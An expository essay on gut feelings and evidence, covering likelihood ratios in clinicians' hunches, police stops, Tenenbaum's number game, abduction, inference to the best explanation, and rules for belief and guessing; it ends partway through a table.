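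Now suppose that a doctor gets a bad feeling about every child who wheezes and about no others, without realising that the wheeze is the cause. In her records, the feeling will also have a ratio of 5. If she multiplies the odds by 5 for the wheeze and by 5 again for the feeling, she will reach a probability of 20%. But the children who worry her are the same 1,040 who wheeze, and only 50 of them need hospital, so the correct probability is still 4.8%.

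To avoid this mistake, we need the likelihood ratio that the hunch has among cases that already share the other evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(signs | ill) / P(signs | not ill) × P(hunch | ill, signs) / P(hunch | not ill, signs)

Here P(hunch | ill, signs) means the probability of the hunch if the child is ill and has those signs. In the example, the last fraction is 1, because the doctor has the feeling about every wheezing child. The hunch would add information if she also responded to something nobody had written down, such as how limply a child lay. If she felt alarm about 40 of the 50 wheezing children who need hospital and half of the 990 who don't, the last fraction would be 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the probability would rise from 4.8% to 7.5%.

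Statistical adjustment does roughly this with real patients by comparing children who have similar signs. Before adjustment, the odds of admission in the English study were 2.47 times as high for children who had given the clinician a gut feeling. After Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for age, wheezing, fever and a few other recorded facts, the figure fell to 1.11, where 1 would mean that the feeling added nothing. They could also largely predict the gut feelings. Given one child who had worried the clinician and one who hadn't, a model based on the symptoms, the examination and the clinician's years of experience could identify the child who had caused worry 82% of the time. The best single predictor was a crackling sound in the lungs, which clinicians heard in 53% of the children who worried them and 10% of the rest.

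The interval around 1.11 runs from 0.65 to 1.89, so the feeling may still have made a modest contribution. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics for 82% of the children who worried them, compared with 26% of the others, and this might have kept some of them out of hospital. Turnbull and colleagues doubt it, because two other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

In Latvia, 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling proved right also had recognised warning signs, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. In a later study, *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models* (Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues, 2022), the same group tested how much the feelings added. The study may include some of the same children. The researchers built one formula from six clinical signs and another from four signs plus the doctor's feelings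 of alarm and reassurance, then tried both on 188 children at other hospitals. The first formula gave a child with a serious infection a higher risk than a child without one 69% of the time, and the second did so 75% of the time.

So the feelings added something, but not much. With the other items in the formula held equal, a gut feeling roughly doubled the odds of a serious infection. The second formula also no longer needed two of the original signs, abnormal breath sounds and whether the child looked ill, presumably because the doctors' feelings already reflected most of what those signs could contribute.

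The Spanish doctors' alarm held up better after adjustment. It was associated with 5.6 times the odds of a serious diagnosis before adjustment and 5.3 times afterwards. But Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any symptom from a list linked to cancer. Most of the patients had at least one, so the adjustment leaves out much of what a doctor would have noticed and could have stated.

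The Belgian ratio has a similar weakness. It measures how much a gut feeling added to a yes-or-no verdict that the illness was not serious. Some of the children who got that verdict must have been drowsier than others or breathing less normally, and both signs made a gut feeling more likely. The feeling would probably have added less to a full list of the signs than it did to the verdict.

A doctor can't easily tell from the feeling whether she has already counted whatever caused it. She can try to work out what is bothering her, as Van den Bruel and colleagues advise, and look for it in other patients. If she decides it is the limpness, she can write "limp" in the notes, but she should then stop counting the feeling separately.

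### Weighing someone else's hunch

The same hunch can justify a bigger change in probability for one listener than for another, depending on what they already know. If a family doctor phones a hospital and says only that she has a bad feeling about a child, the hospital doctor should use the overall likelihood ratio of her feeling, because it is his only evidence of the wheeze and everything else she noticed. If he has already read her notes, he should use the smaller ratio that applies among children with those signs. On the English figures, her call would change his estimate if he hadn't read the notes, but would barely change it if he had.

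Listeners have to be just as careful with a colleague's overall verdict, because it may already reflect evidence they have. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues, 2025), doctors in Basel briefly assessed 444 adults and marked on a scale how likely each was to have a bacterial infection. These first impressions distinguished bacterial infections from other cases better than any of the blood tests in the study. But the doctors already knew the history that the triage nurse had taken, so anyone who raised a doctor's estimate because of that history would be counting it twice.

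Two people's hunches may also have a common source. *Patients’ gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals’ decision making* cites a likelihood ratio of 14.4 for parents' feeling that an illness is different from earlier ones. If we multiplied this by the doctors' 25.5, the probability of a serious infection in the Belgian children would rise from 0.18% to about 40%. But the parents' worry was one of the strongest triggers of the doctors' gut feelings. With other features held equal, it multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. When a doctor is worried because the parents are, the doctor's hunch adds little new evidence, so multiplying the two ratios overstates the probability.

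Parents' hunches were much weaker evidence at the Latvian hospital, where the ratio was only 1.4. Most parents there thought the illness was different, including 59% of those whose child had no serious infection. Urbane and colleagues suggest that the question works better in family doctors' surgeries, because children tend to reach a hospital only when they are more ill than usual. A ratio from one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

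If the listener has no record of the person's past hunches, the person's experience may help as a substitute, but it doesn't guarantee a better ratio. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which doctors referred some patients on a gut feeling. Of those patients, 43% had cancer when the doctor had over 15 years' experience, compared with 26% for other doctors. In Latvia, the ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, although the intervals overlap. But in Belgium, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings than their juniors, and theirs were no more accurate.

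Listeners also respond to things that have no bearing on a hunch's accuracy. According to *Physicians’ appraisal of parental concerns*, doctors' assessment of a parent's worry depends partly on whether the parent has several children and on how tired the doctor is. In Latvia, the number of children made no difference to how well parents' worry predicted serious infection, and a doctor's tiredness can't make a parent more or less reliable.

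A hunch can sometimes improve a prediction even if nobody has expressed it. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are worried about. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), a model used the frequency of nurses' observations, together with patients' vital signs, to predict death or cardiac arrest in intensive care. About 26% of the patients it flagged went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, compared with 12% of those flagged by a standard score based on vital signs alone. The model also flagged slightly more of the patients who deteriorated. Some of this gain may not come from nurses' worries, because the model learned from the data how much weight to give each sign, while the standard score used fixed points.

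### Why the law may refuse a hunch

Many hospitals accept unexplained worry as a reason to act. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that early warning systems often include a nurse's worry as a criterion, so that a nurse can call for help when the other signs look normal. But Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that some specialists rejected referrals that were based on a gut feeling, so some family doctors left such feelings out of their letters. The family doctors recalled rejected patients who later proved to have cancer, but they may have forgotten those who did not have it.

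American law is stricter with the police. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that an officer who stops and frisks someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify it, and that a mere "hunch" is not enough. Martin McFadden, an experienced detective in Cleveland, had noticed two men on a street corner but could not say exactly what first drew his attention. He watched them walk past a shop and look in through the window about a dozen times between them. He suspected a robbery, patted them down and found two guns. The Court upheld the search because of what he had seen the men do. His hunch gave him a reason to keep watching, much as a doctor's gut feeling is a reason to examine the child again.

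From a Bayesian point of view, this rule can throw away good evidence. If McFadden's hunches had a likelihood ratio of 25, they would be more informative than many facts he could put into words. But a court usually cannot find out the ratio. Criminal courts mostly see hunches that led to a gun or drugs, and a judge who knows that the officer found a gun will be inclined to think well of the decision to search. An officer can also invent a hunch afterwards, whereas a witness or a camera may contradict a claim about what someone did. And a hunch may be a reaction to a person's race, which neither the officer nor the court could detect from the feeling alone.

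But a stated reason can still be a poor one. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) analysed about three million police stops in New York City over five years. Officers had to record their reasons on a form with boxes such as "furtive movements". For stops where the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon, Goel, Rao and Shroff used the information available before each search to estimate the chance of finding one. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance was below 1%. Black and Hispanic people were disproportionately likely to be stopped when the chance was this low.

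Goel, Rao and Shroff based their estimates on people whom officers had chosen to stop, so the results reflect whatever the officers sensed, including any tacit evidence that the form leaves out. Some individual hunches may have been much better than the average, but in these stops as a group, officers acting on both their suspicions and their stated reasons found a weapon in fewer than 1 in 100 searches.

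The officers' suspicions may still have been informative. If one passer-by in 1,000 carried an illegal weapon, a success rate of 1% would mean that suspicion had multiplied the odds by about ten. Nobody knows how much it actually raised them, because the police didn't search a random sample of the people they ignored. But 99 out of 100 people searched would still have had no weapon, and they would have suffered for the officer's mistake.

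Goel, Rao and Shroff also found that the police could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of success. A simple rule that officers could apply on the street would have done nearly as well.

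## How can very little evidence support a specific conclusion?

The hunches about sick children answered a yes-or-no question. In other leaps, people pick one answer out of a great many, often after seeing only a few examples.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied such leaps with a game. He asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. He showed them one or four numbers, supposedly picked at random from those the program accepts. They then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

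After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers such as 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. This doesn't follow logically, since a program that accepts all even numbers would also accept these four.

Bayes' rule explains why "powers of two" is still the better answer. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so if the program accepts only those, each has a 1 in 6 chance of being the example shown. If the program accepts all 50 even numbers up to 100, each has a 1 in 50 chance. Each example that fits both hypotheses therefore favours "powers of two" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.3, and these factors multiply across examples.

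| Examples seen | How strongly they favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 69 to 1 |
| 3 | 579 to 1 |
| 4 | 4,823 to 1 |

Under Tenenbaum's size principle, a hypothesis that covers *k* numbers gives *n* examples a probability of (1/*k*)ⁿ if it covers them all, and 0 if it doesn't. If the program accepted every even number, there would be only 1 chance in 4,823 that four random examples would all be powers of two.

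Four examples don't always give such strong support. The numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 favour "multiples of ten" over "multiples of five" by only 16 to 1, because the second set is just twice as large. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple rule and favour "16 to 23" over "15 to 24" by only 2.4 to 1. Many similar ranges are supported nearly as well. With these examples, people's ratings fell gradually, dropping below 0.5 for numbers more than two or three beyond the ones they had seen.

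Tenenbaum built a model with 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 were ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 were mathematical rules such as "odd", "square" or "ends in 7". He gave each group half the prior probability, so a typical rule started out far more probable than a typical range. The model predicts a number's rating by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number.

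The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the narrowest hypothesis. Tenenbaum also tested the idea with made-up words for photographed objects. People who saw three Dalmatians with the same new name took it to mean Dalmatians, not dogs in general. The model fit the results of this word-learning test even better.

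Eight people is a tiny sample, and Tenenbaum based his hypotheses partly on earlier research into which numbers people find similar, and that must have helped the fit. The results also don't show that anyone mentally checks 5,083 hypotheses. Tenenbaum suggests that the brain may use shortcuts that give roughly the same answers.

### What the players already knew

One problem with the size principle is that it always favours the hypothesis that the program accepts only the numbers we have seen. If those are 2, 8, 16 and 64, this hypothesis is narrower than "powers of two", and the four examples favour it by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Tenenbaum's model avoids this conclusion because he left such odd sets off his list of hypotheses, which amounts to giving them a prior of zero.

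Without priors of this kind, the four numbers would support hardly any conclusion. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers up to 100. A player who thought them all equally probable would, after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, consider 32 no more likely to be acceptable than 87. A player can leap to "powers of two" because she already knows a lot about what sort of rule a person would put in a program. If that knowledge is sound, her leap from only four numbers is reasonable.

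She also needs to know where the examples came from. Suppose she had picked 16, 8, 2 and 64 herself and asked the program about each. It would have accepted all four under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio between "powers of two" and "even numbers" would be 1. The same four numbers can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on how they were chosen.

### "Einstein's Arrogance"

We can measure evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of a claim, so a ratio of 4,823 is about 12 bits. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this measure to scientific theories. According to a famous story, a journalist asked Albert Einstein in 1919 what he would do if that year's eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

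Yudkowsky thinks this was less foolhardy than it sounds. Imagine a million possible theories, all equally probable at first, of which one is true.

| Bits of evidence for a theory | Its probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 17 | 12% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 23 | 89% |
| 27 | 99.3% |

With a million possible theories, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to make one as likely as all the others together. Yudkowsky argues that this holds for hunches as much as for explicit reasoning. A hunch may be "mysterious to the huncher", but a brain with only 19 bits of evidence can't pick out one theory in a million, consciously or otherwise. So when the right equations first occurred to Einstein, he must already have had most of the evidence he needed. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough to make them 55% likely. He probably had much more, and so had good reason to be confident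 before the eclipse.

The obvious objection is that Einstein could have been lucky. If enough people pick theories at random, one of them may pick the true one. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on the essay that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein might have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Physicists have loved wrong theories before. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson proposed that atoms were tiny whirlpools in the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space. Work on the idea had already stalled when the physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that it "ought to be true even if it is not".

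Both sides are partly right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose serious physicists propose ten wrong theories for every right one, while blind guessers would propose about a million. The physicists must then have evidence worth a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 bits. Luck can't explain that, and Yudkowsky is right that most of the support comes before anyone names the theory. Yet each new theory still has only a 1 in 11 chance of being true, which is too low for its inventor to be confident in it yet.

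Now suppose the theory passes a test whose result is 100 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. The result adds fewer than 7 bits of evidence but raises the theory's probability from 9% to 91%. The test supplies less than a third of the total evidence, but we still need it to justify accepting the theory.

The argument also assumes that we can count the possible theories and treat them as equally probable, but nobody knows how to do this for theories of gravity. Einstein required his equations to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and to take the same form in every system of coordinates, and requirements like these rule out nearly all possible theories. Such a requirement can replace many observations if physicists have good grounds for it. If it is only a matter of taste, it will make them just as confident but no more likely to be right, as presumably happened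 with Thomson's admirers.

### Peirce's guessing instinct

Bayes' rule divides credence among the hypotheses being considered, but it doesn't generate them. A player who had never heard of powers of two might settle on "even numbers", and she couldn't tell from the calculation that a better answer was missing.

Charles Peirce, who beat chance at judging weights he could hardly tell apart, worked on this problem for most of his life. He called the process of forming explanatory hypotheses "abduction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his outline of it. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

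The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that this outline can't describe how anyone gets a new idea, because A already appears in the second step. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* describes two scholarly readings of Peirce. In one, abduction is an instinctive process that produces hypotheses. In the other, it is a procedure for deciding which available hypothesis most deserves investigation. The second reading fits the outline better, but it doesn't explain where the hypotheses came from.

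Peirce thought that instinct played a large part in guessing correctly. He imagined a physicist who sees something new in his laboratory. For all the physicist knows, the cause might be the positions of the planets, or some magic words that the dowager empress of China spoke a year ago. Peirce wrote that there are "trillions of trillions" of such hypotheses, but the physicist gets it nearly right after a dozen guesses at most. Peirce concluded that the human mind must be "akin to the truth", with a natural tendency to guess well.

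Peirce's puzzle is much the same as Yudkowsky's. Picking one hypothesis from a trillion trillion takes about 80 bits of information, and allowing a dozen guesses reduces that by fewer than 4 bits. Yudkowsky gets the rest from evidence, while Peirce relies on an instinct, which would act as a very good prior.

Peirce knew of the objection that people tried astrology and magic first and only gradually learned what kinds of explanation work. I find this objection persuasive. A modern physicist ignores the dowager empress because of what earlier physicists found out, often by guessing wrong. People also guessed at the causes of infectious disease for thousands of years without much success, so any instinct for the truth doesn't seem to extend to germs. We may well have some inborn sense of how everyday objects and other people behave, but that would be more modest than the instinct Peirce had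 in mind.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for something else, also called inference to the best explanation: concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each decided that the best explanation was an unknown planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

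Leverrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also didn't quite match predictions. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, close to the Sun. No such planet exists, and the right explanation turned out to be general relativity, which nobody had thought of in 1859. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this kind of mistake believing "the best of a bad lot". To trust the best explanation on our list, we need some reason to think the true one is on it, and he saw no reason to suppose people have a special gift for putting it there.

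One solution is to add "none of the above" to the list, so that it must contain the truth. But nobody knows what "none of the above" predicts. Suppose our mechanic thinks a noise comes from either a worn bearing or a loose heat shield. She gives each a prior of 0.45 and keeps 0.1 for anything else. She then finds that the noise stops whenever the headlights are on. She estimates that this would have a 2% chance with a worn bearing and a 0.1% chance with a loose shield.

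If she considers only these two explanations, she will be 95% sure it is the bearing. But she also has to estimate how probable the headlight effect would be if the cause were neither of these. If she says 1%, the probability that it is the bearing is still 86%. If she says 20%, that probability falls to 31%, and the probability that it is something else is 68%. She can't work out which figure to use, because she would first have to think of the other causes.

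The mechanic's best explanation made the evidence very surprising, which was a reason to look for others. The philosophers Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed that we should accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough in its own right. Nobody has a precise standard for "good enough", and an explanation can't be ruled out just because it gives the evidence a low probability. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, even when "the coin is fair" is the correct explanation. Theo Kuipers suggested a more cautious conclusion, that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others on the list. The mechanic could safely believe this, but it wouldn't tell her whether to replace the bearing.

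### Extra credit for the best explanation

Some philosophers think that when the true explanation is on the list, the best explanation deserves more credence than Bayes' rule gives it, and people do seem to reason this way. *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (Douven, 2020) describes an experiment in which people saw ten balls drawn from one of two urns. The first urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the second held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, people rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. Their explanation ratings helped predict their credences, even after allowing for the correct probabilities. Those who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

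Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that any rule of this kind is either redundant or irrational. We don't need the rule if it gives the same results as Bayes' rule, and if it gives different results, a bookmaker can offer us a set of bets that we would accept but that guarantees we lose money.

To see how, suppose a fair coin decides whether a bag contains two violet balls and one green, or two green and one violet. You draw a violet ball. For each hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence, which gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for "mostly violet" and 1/6 for "mostly green". Scaled to add up to 1, these become 2/3 and 1/3. Now add a bonus of 1/6 to the better explanation before scaling:

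credence in "mostly violet" = (1/3 + 1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/4

Before you draw, the bookmaker asks you to sell him a ticket that pays $12 if your ball matches the majority in the bag. The chance of a match is 2/3, so you accept $8. You then draw a ball. Whatever its colour, the bonus makes you 3/4 sure that it matches the majority, so you buy the ticket back for $9. You have lost $1 for certain, and you could have predicted this before the draw.

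Douven replies that a guaranteed loss may be worth it if we get something in return, just as people who eat in restaurants foreseeably lose money but get a meal. He thinks the bonus can give us speed in return.

Douven tested this with simulated coins. A coin's chance of landing heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and all eleven values started with the same credence. After each toss, one simulated reasoner updated its credences using Bayes' rule. The other did the same but added a bonus of 0.05 to its credence in the value closest to the share of heads so far. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each value and recorded when each reasoner first gave the true value a credence above 0.9.

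The reasoner with the bonus usually reached the right conclusion first. With a coin that always landed heads, this took 14 tosses instead of 23. But early on, the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. A fair coin has about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times in ten tosses, so about 75% of the time the bonus after the tenth toss goes at least partly to the wrong value. Average Brier scores were slightly worse with the bonus for most coins, but the differences were not statistically significant.

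Whether to give up some accuracy for speed depends on the situation, so Douven also simulated doctors in an intensive care unit. Each patient had an unknown condition with eleven possible values, like the coins, and one test result came in per unit of time. The patient's risk of death rose while the doctor waited. The doctor acted once they were 90% confident in one value, and this helped the patient if the value was right and harmed the patient if it was wrong.

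Douven started with 200 simulated doctors, of whom 50 used Bayes' rule, 50 used the bonus and 100 used two other rules that reward good explanations. Each doctor treated 100 patients. Douven then kept the half whose patients did best, added a copy of each, and repeated the process for 100 generations. He ran the simulation 100 times, and the doctors who used Bayes' rule consistently died out.

The doctors with the simple bonus nearly died out at the start, when their bonuses averaged about 0.125, but they were the most common in the final generations. Those who survived used a bonus of about 0.01. On average, they would have saved 14 more patients in every 10,000 than doctors using one of the two other explanatory rules, and 24 more than doctors using the second. So extra credit for explanation can help, at least in this simulation, but the right amount was very small and too much did serious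 harm.

### The Bayesian replies

Reaching 0.9 quickly isn't much of an achievement in itself. Consider a reasoner who waits for ten tosses, becomes certain that the coin's chance of heads equals the share so far, and never changes her mind. If she is ever right, she is right on the tenth toss, which is sooner than either of Douven's reasoners usually gets there. But if the coin is fair, she has about a 75% chance of being wrong forever.

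A better reply uses a theorem that extends a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good. The theorem shows that, judged by your present credences, no plan for responding to evidence has a higher expected value than updating by Bayes' rule and then choosing the option with the highest expected value. Douven objects to arguments of this type because your present credences may be mistaken, and you are about to replace them anyway. That is generally a fair worry, but in his hospital all eleven conditions really were equally common, as the doctors assumed, so their starting credences were exactly right.

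The doctors who used Bayes' rule must therefore have lost because of when they acted. Every doctor had to wait until they were 90% confident, though a patient who is getting worse may be better off if the doctor acts at 70%. A bonus gets the doctor to 90% sooner, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. If the doctors could have chosen the best moment to act, no other rule would have beaten Bayes' rule on average. Douven chose a fixed threshold because research suggests that real doctors use one. A small bonus might be a useful correction for a doctor who can't help waiting until she is 90% sure, but she would do better to drop that threshold.

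Other simulations have also favoured explanatory reasoning. Trpin and Pellert (2019), in *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, found that when reasoners were unsure how each toss had landed, an explanatory rule more often gave the true value a high probability. Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes’s Rule in a Social Setting*, simulated reasoners who used one another's credences as well as their own evidence, and reported that the explanatory rule did better on "every desirable criterion". But these reasoners averaged their credences with those of others who roughly agreed with them, whereas a thorough Bayesian would treat another person's credence as a clue to what that person had seen. So the simulation compared two mixtures of rules, neither of which was fully Bayesian.

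Lipton thought that we don't have to choose between the two approaches. Bayes' rule requires a prior for each hypothesis, and often a judgement of how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. He suggested using explanatory considerations to set these. A simple theory that would explain a lot could start with a higher credence than a contrived one, just as "powers of two" starts with a higher credence than "powers of two except 4 and 32". The bookmaker can't exploit this, because the higher credence is set before the betting starts. This leaves open how much freedom people have in choosing their priors.

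People may still give too much weight to how well a theory explains the evidence. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. Someone who gives a theory a higher prior probability because it is simple, and then raises that probability because the theory is the best explanation, may be counting its simplicity twice.

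## May one believe what the evidence does not make probable?

The mechanic's record supports a credence of 0.67 that the car will break down. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether she may go further and simply believe that it will. In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford answered that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He was vague about how much evidence is sufficient, as Skipper notes in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, but he presumably meant far more than an even chance.

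The philosopher William James argued in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we have two aims in forming beliefs, which he put as "Believe truth! Shun error!" These aims conflict, because we could be sure of holding every true belief only by believing everything, and sure of avoiding every false one only by believing nothing. Everyone has to settle somewhere in between, and James thought that where we settle depends on our "passional nature" and not on reason alone. He thought that people who would rather have no beliefs than a false one were only showing a "private horror of becoming a dupe".

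### The price of a false belief

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, sets out a simple way to make James's idea exact, which draws on work by the philosophers Thomas Kelly, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Let *R* be the value of being right about a claim and *W* the cost of being wrong, and let suspending judgement count as 0. If the evidence gives the claim a probability of *p*, then

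expected value of believing = *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

This is above zero, and believing is therefore better than suspending judgement, only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*).

If the mechanic thinks a false belief is exactly as bad as a true one is good, the fraction is 1/2, and she should believe that the car will break down. If she thinks a false belief is three times as bad, the fraction is 3/4, and she should suspend judgement. Two mechanics with the same ear and the same record could therefore differ without either misreading the evidence. Kelly used this reasoning to argue that the same evidence can make different beliefs rational for different people. On this account, Clifford and James disagree about how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is. Someone who won't believe anything less than 99% probable treats a false belief as 99 times as bad as a true one is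 good.

Under this rule, a person who values truth much more than safety can believe a claim on weak evidence. But however much they value truth, they should never believe a claim with a probability below 1/2, because believing its negation would have a higher expected value.

### The lottery paradox

On the confidence-threshold view, which philosophers often call the Lockean thesis after John Locke, we should believe whatever is probable enough. The philosopher Henry Kyburg found a problem with it in 1961.

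Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so we should believe of each one that it will lose. If it is rational to believe each of two things, it seems rational to believe both together. By adding one ticket at a time, we reach the belief that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. With a higher threshold, a bigger lottery gives the same result. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but we would then believe hardly anything.

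Kyburg's solution was to deny that we may always combine our beliefs. At a threshold of 0.99, we can believe that the first nine tickets will all lose, which has a probability of 0.991, but not that the first eleven will. Weighing the values of true and false belief supports his view. A threshold of 0.99 means that *W* is 99 times *R*, so let *R* be 1 and *W* be 99. Of our thousand separate beliefs, 999 will be true and one false, which gives 999 − 99 = 900. If we also believed that no ticket will win, we would certainly lose 99. Someone who cares only about truth and error should therefore keep the thousand beliefs, knowing that one is false, but not combine them.

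The drawback of Kyburg's view is that a long argument can fail even though every premise is rational to believe and every step is valid, and we constantly reason by putting beliefs together. Other philosophers say we shouldn't believe outright that ticket 1 will lose, since we don't know that it will. But most people believe their parked car is where they left it, even though the chance that someone has stolen it is greater than the chance that ticket 1 will win a lottery with many millions of tickets.

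### What is wrong with believing on a coin toss?

Someone makes a belief gamble when they believe a claim outright even though the evidence makes it no more likely to be true than false. Skipper's example is Mr Hazard, who has no idea whether the number of stars in the universe is odd or even but decides to believe that it is odd. Almost everyone thinks this is irrational. Skipper tried to prove that it is from the assumption that true beliefs are good and false ones are bad, and found this surprisingly difficult.

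Suppose we should never choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. This principle doesn't rule out Mr Hazard's belief, because if the number is odd, he does better than someone who suspends judgement. A rule that we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome would rule out his belief, but it would also rule out believing anything less than certain.

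Expected value gives a less extreme rule, but the result depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If *R* and *W* are equal, Mr Hazard's belief has an expected value of 0, the same as suspending judgement, so he may do either. If a true belief has a value of 2 and a false one has a value of −1, his belief has an expected value of 0.5, and suspending judgement would be a mistake. We can use expected value to forbid belief gambles only if we assume that a false belief is always worse than a true one is good.

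Skipper sees no good reason to assume that a false belief is worse than a true one is good. False beliefs may well do more practical harm than true ones do good, but the argument is supposed to concern only their value as beliefs. Dorst has suggested comparing Ann, who suspends judgement about the number of stars, with Bob, who believes both that it is odd and that it is even. Bob is sure to have one true belief and one false one, so if Ann is better off, his false belief must outweigh his true one. Skipper replies that we prefer Ann's position because Bob is being irrational, and that we can't use this judgement to explain what makes beliefs irrational.

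A ban on contradictions doesn't help either, because Mr Hazard can believe "odd" or believe "even" without believing both. A stronger principle, that evidence which permits believing a claim never permits believing its opposite, does work when *R* and *W* are equal. Mr Hazard's evidence supports "odd" and "even" equally, so if it can't permit both beliefs, it permits neither. But this principle is much more controversial than the ban on belief gambles. It also follows from that ban, so it gives little independent reason to accept the ban.

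Skipper concludes that we must either make an assumption we can't defend, accept that belief gambles are sometimes rational, or stop deriving the rules of belief from the value of being right. People who choose the third option might say that we have a duty to follow the evidence, whether or not this gives us more true beliefs. Or they might follow the philosopher Timothy Williamson and explain rational belief in terms of knowledge. Even if Mr Hazard is right about the stars, he doesn't know it, since his belief is just a lucky guess. This seems the most natural explanation of what is wrong with his belief, and it doesn't depend on how bad it is to be wrong. But it would probably also rule out many beliefs that aren't gambles, including the mechanic's belief at odds of two to one.

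### Guessing a law school

People hold guesses to a looser standard than beliefs, but they still think some guesses are better than others. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine that Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, although it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is also fine. But "Harvard" would be a strange guess, and so would "Yale, Stanford or NYU", even though its probability is 70%, compared with 68% for "Yale or Harvard".

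The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed a rule for such choices in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). He wanted answers to be true, but also to tell us something, so he subtracted a penalty for each possibility that an answer leaves open:

value of an answer = its probability − *q* × (share of the possible answers it leaves open)

Here *q* measures boldness, from 0 to 1. "Yale" leaves open one school out of four, so for the boldest person its value is 0.38 − 0.25, or 0.13. "Yale or Harvard" is worth 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18. In general, adding a school raises an answer's value if the school's probability is above *q*/4. That threshold is never more than 25%, so everyone should include Harvard, at 30%, rather than answer just "Yale".

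Dorst and Mandelkern object instead to how Levi's rule ranks answers that aren't the best. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "he will" is worth 0.38 − *q*/2, which is negative when *q* is above 0.76. A contradiction is always worth 0, because it has no chance of being true and leaves nothing open. A person that bold would therefore have to rate "he will and he won't" above "he will".

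Their own rule multiplies instead of subtracting:

value of a guess = *P* × *J*^(share of the possible answers it rules out)

*P* is the guess's probability, and *J*, named after James, is a number no lower than 1 that measures how much the guesser cares about being specific. False guesses are worth nothing. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so with *J* at 16 its value is 0.38 × 16^(3/4), or 3.04.

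| Guess | Probability | Value if *J* = 1 | *J* = 2 | *J* = 5 | *J* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **3.04** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.72 |
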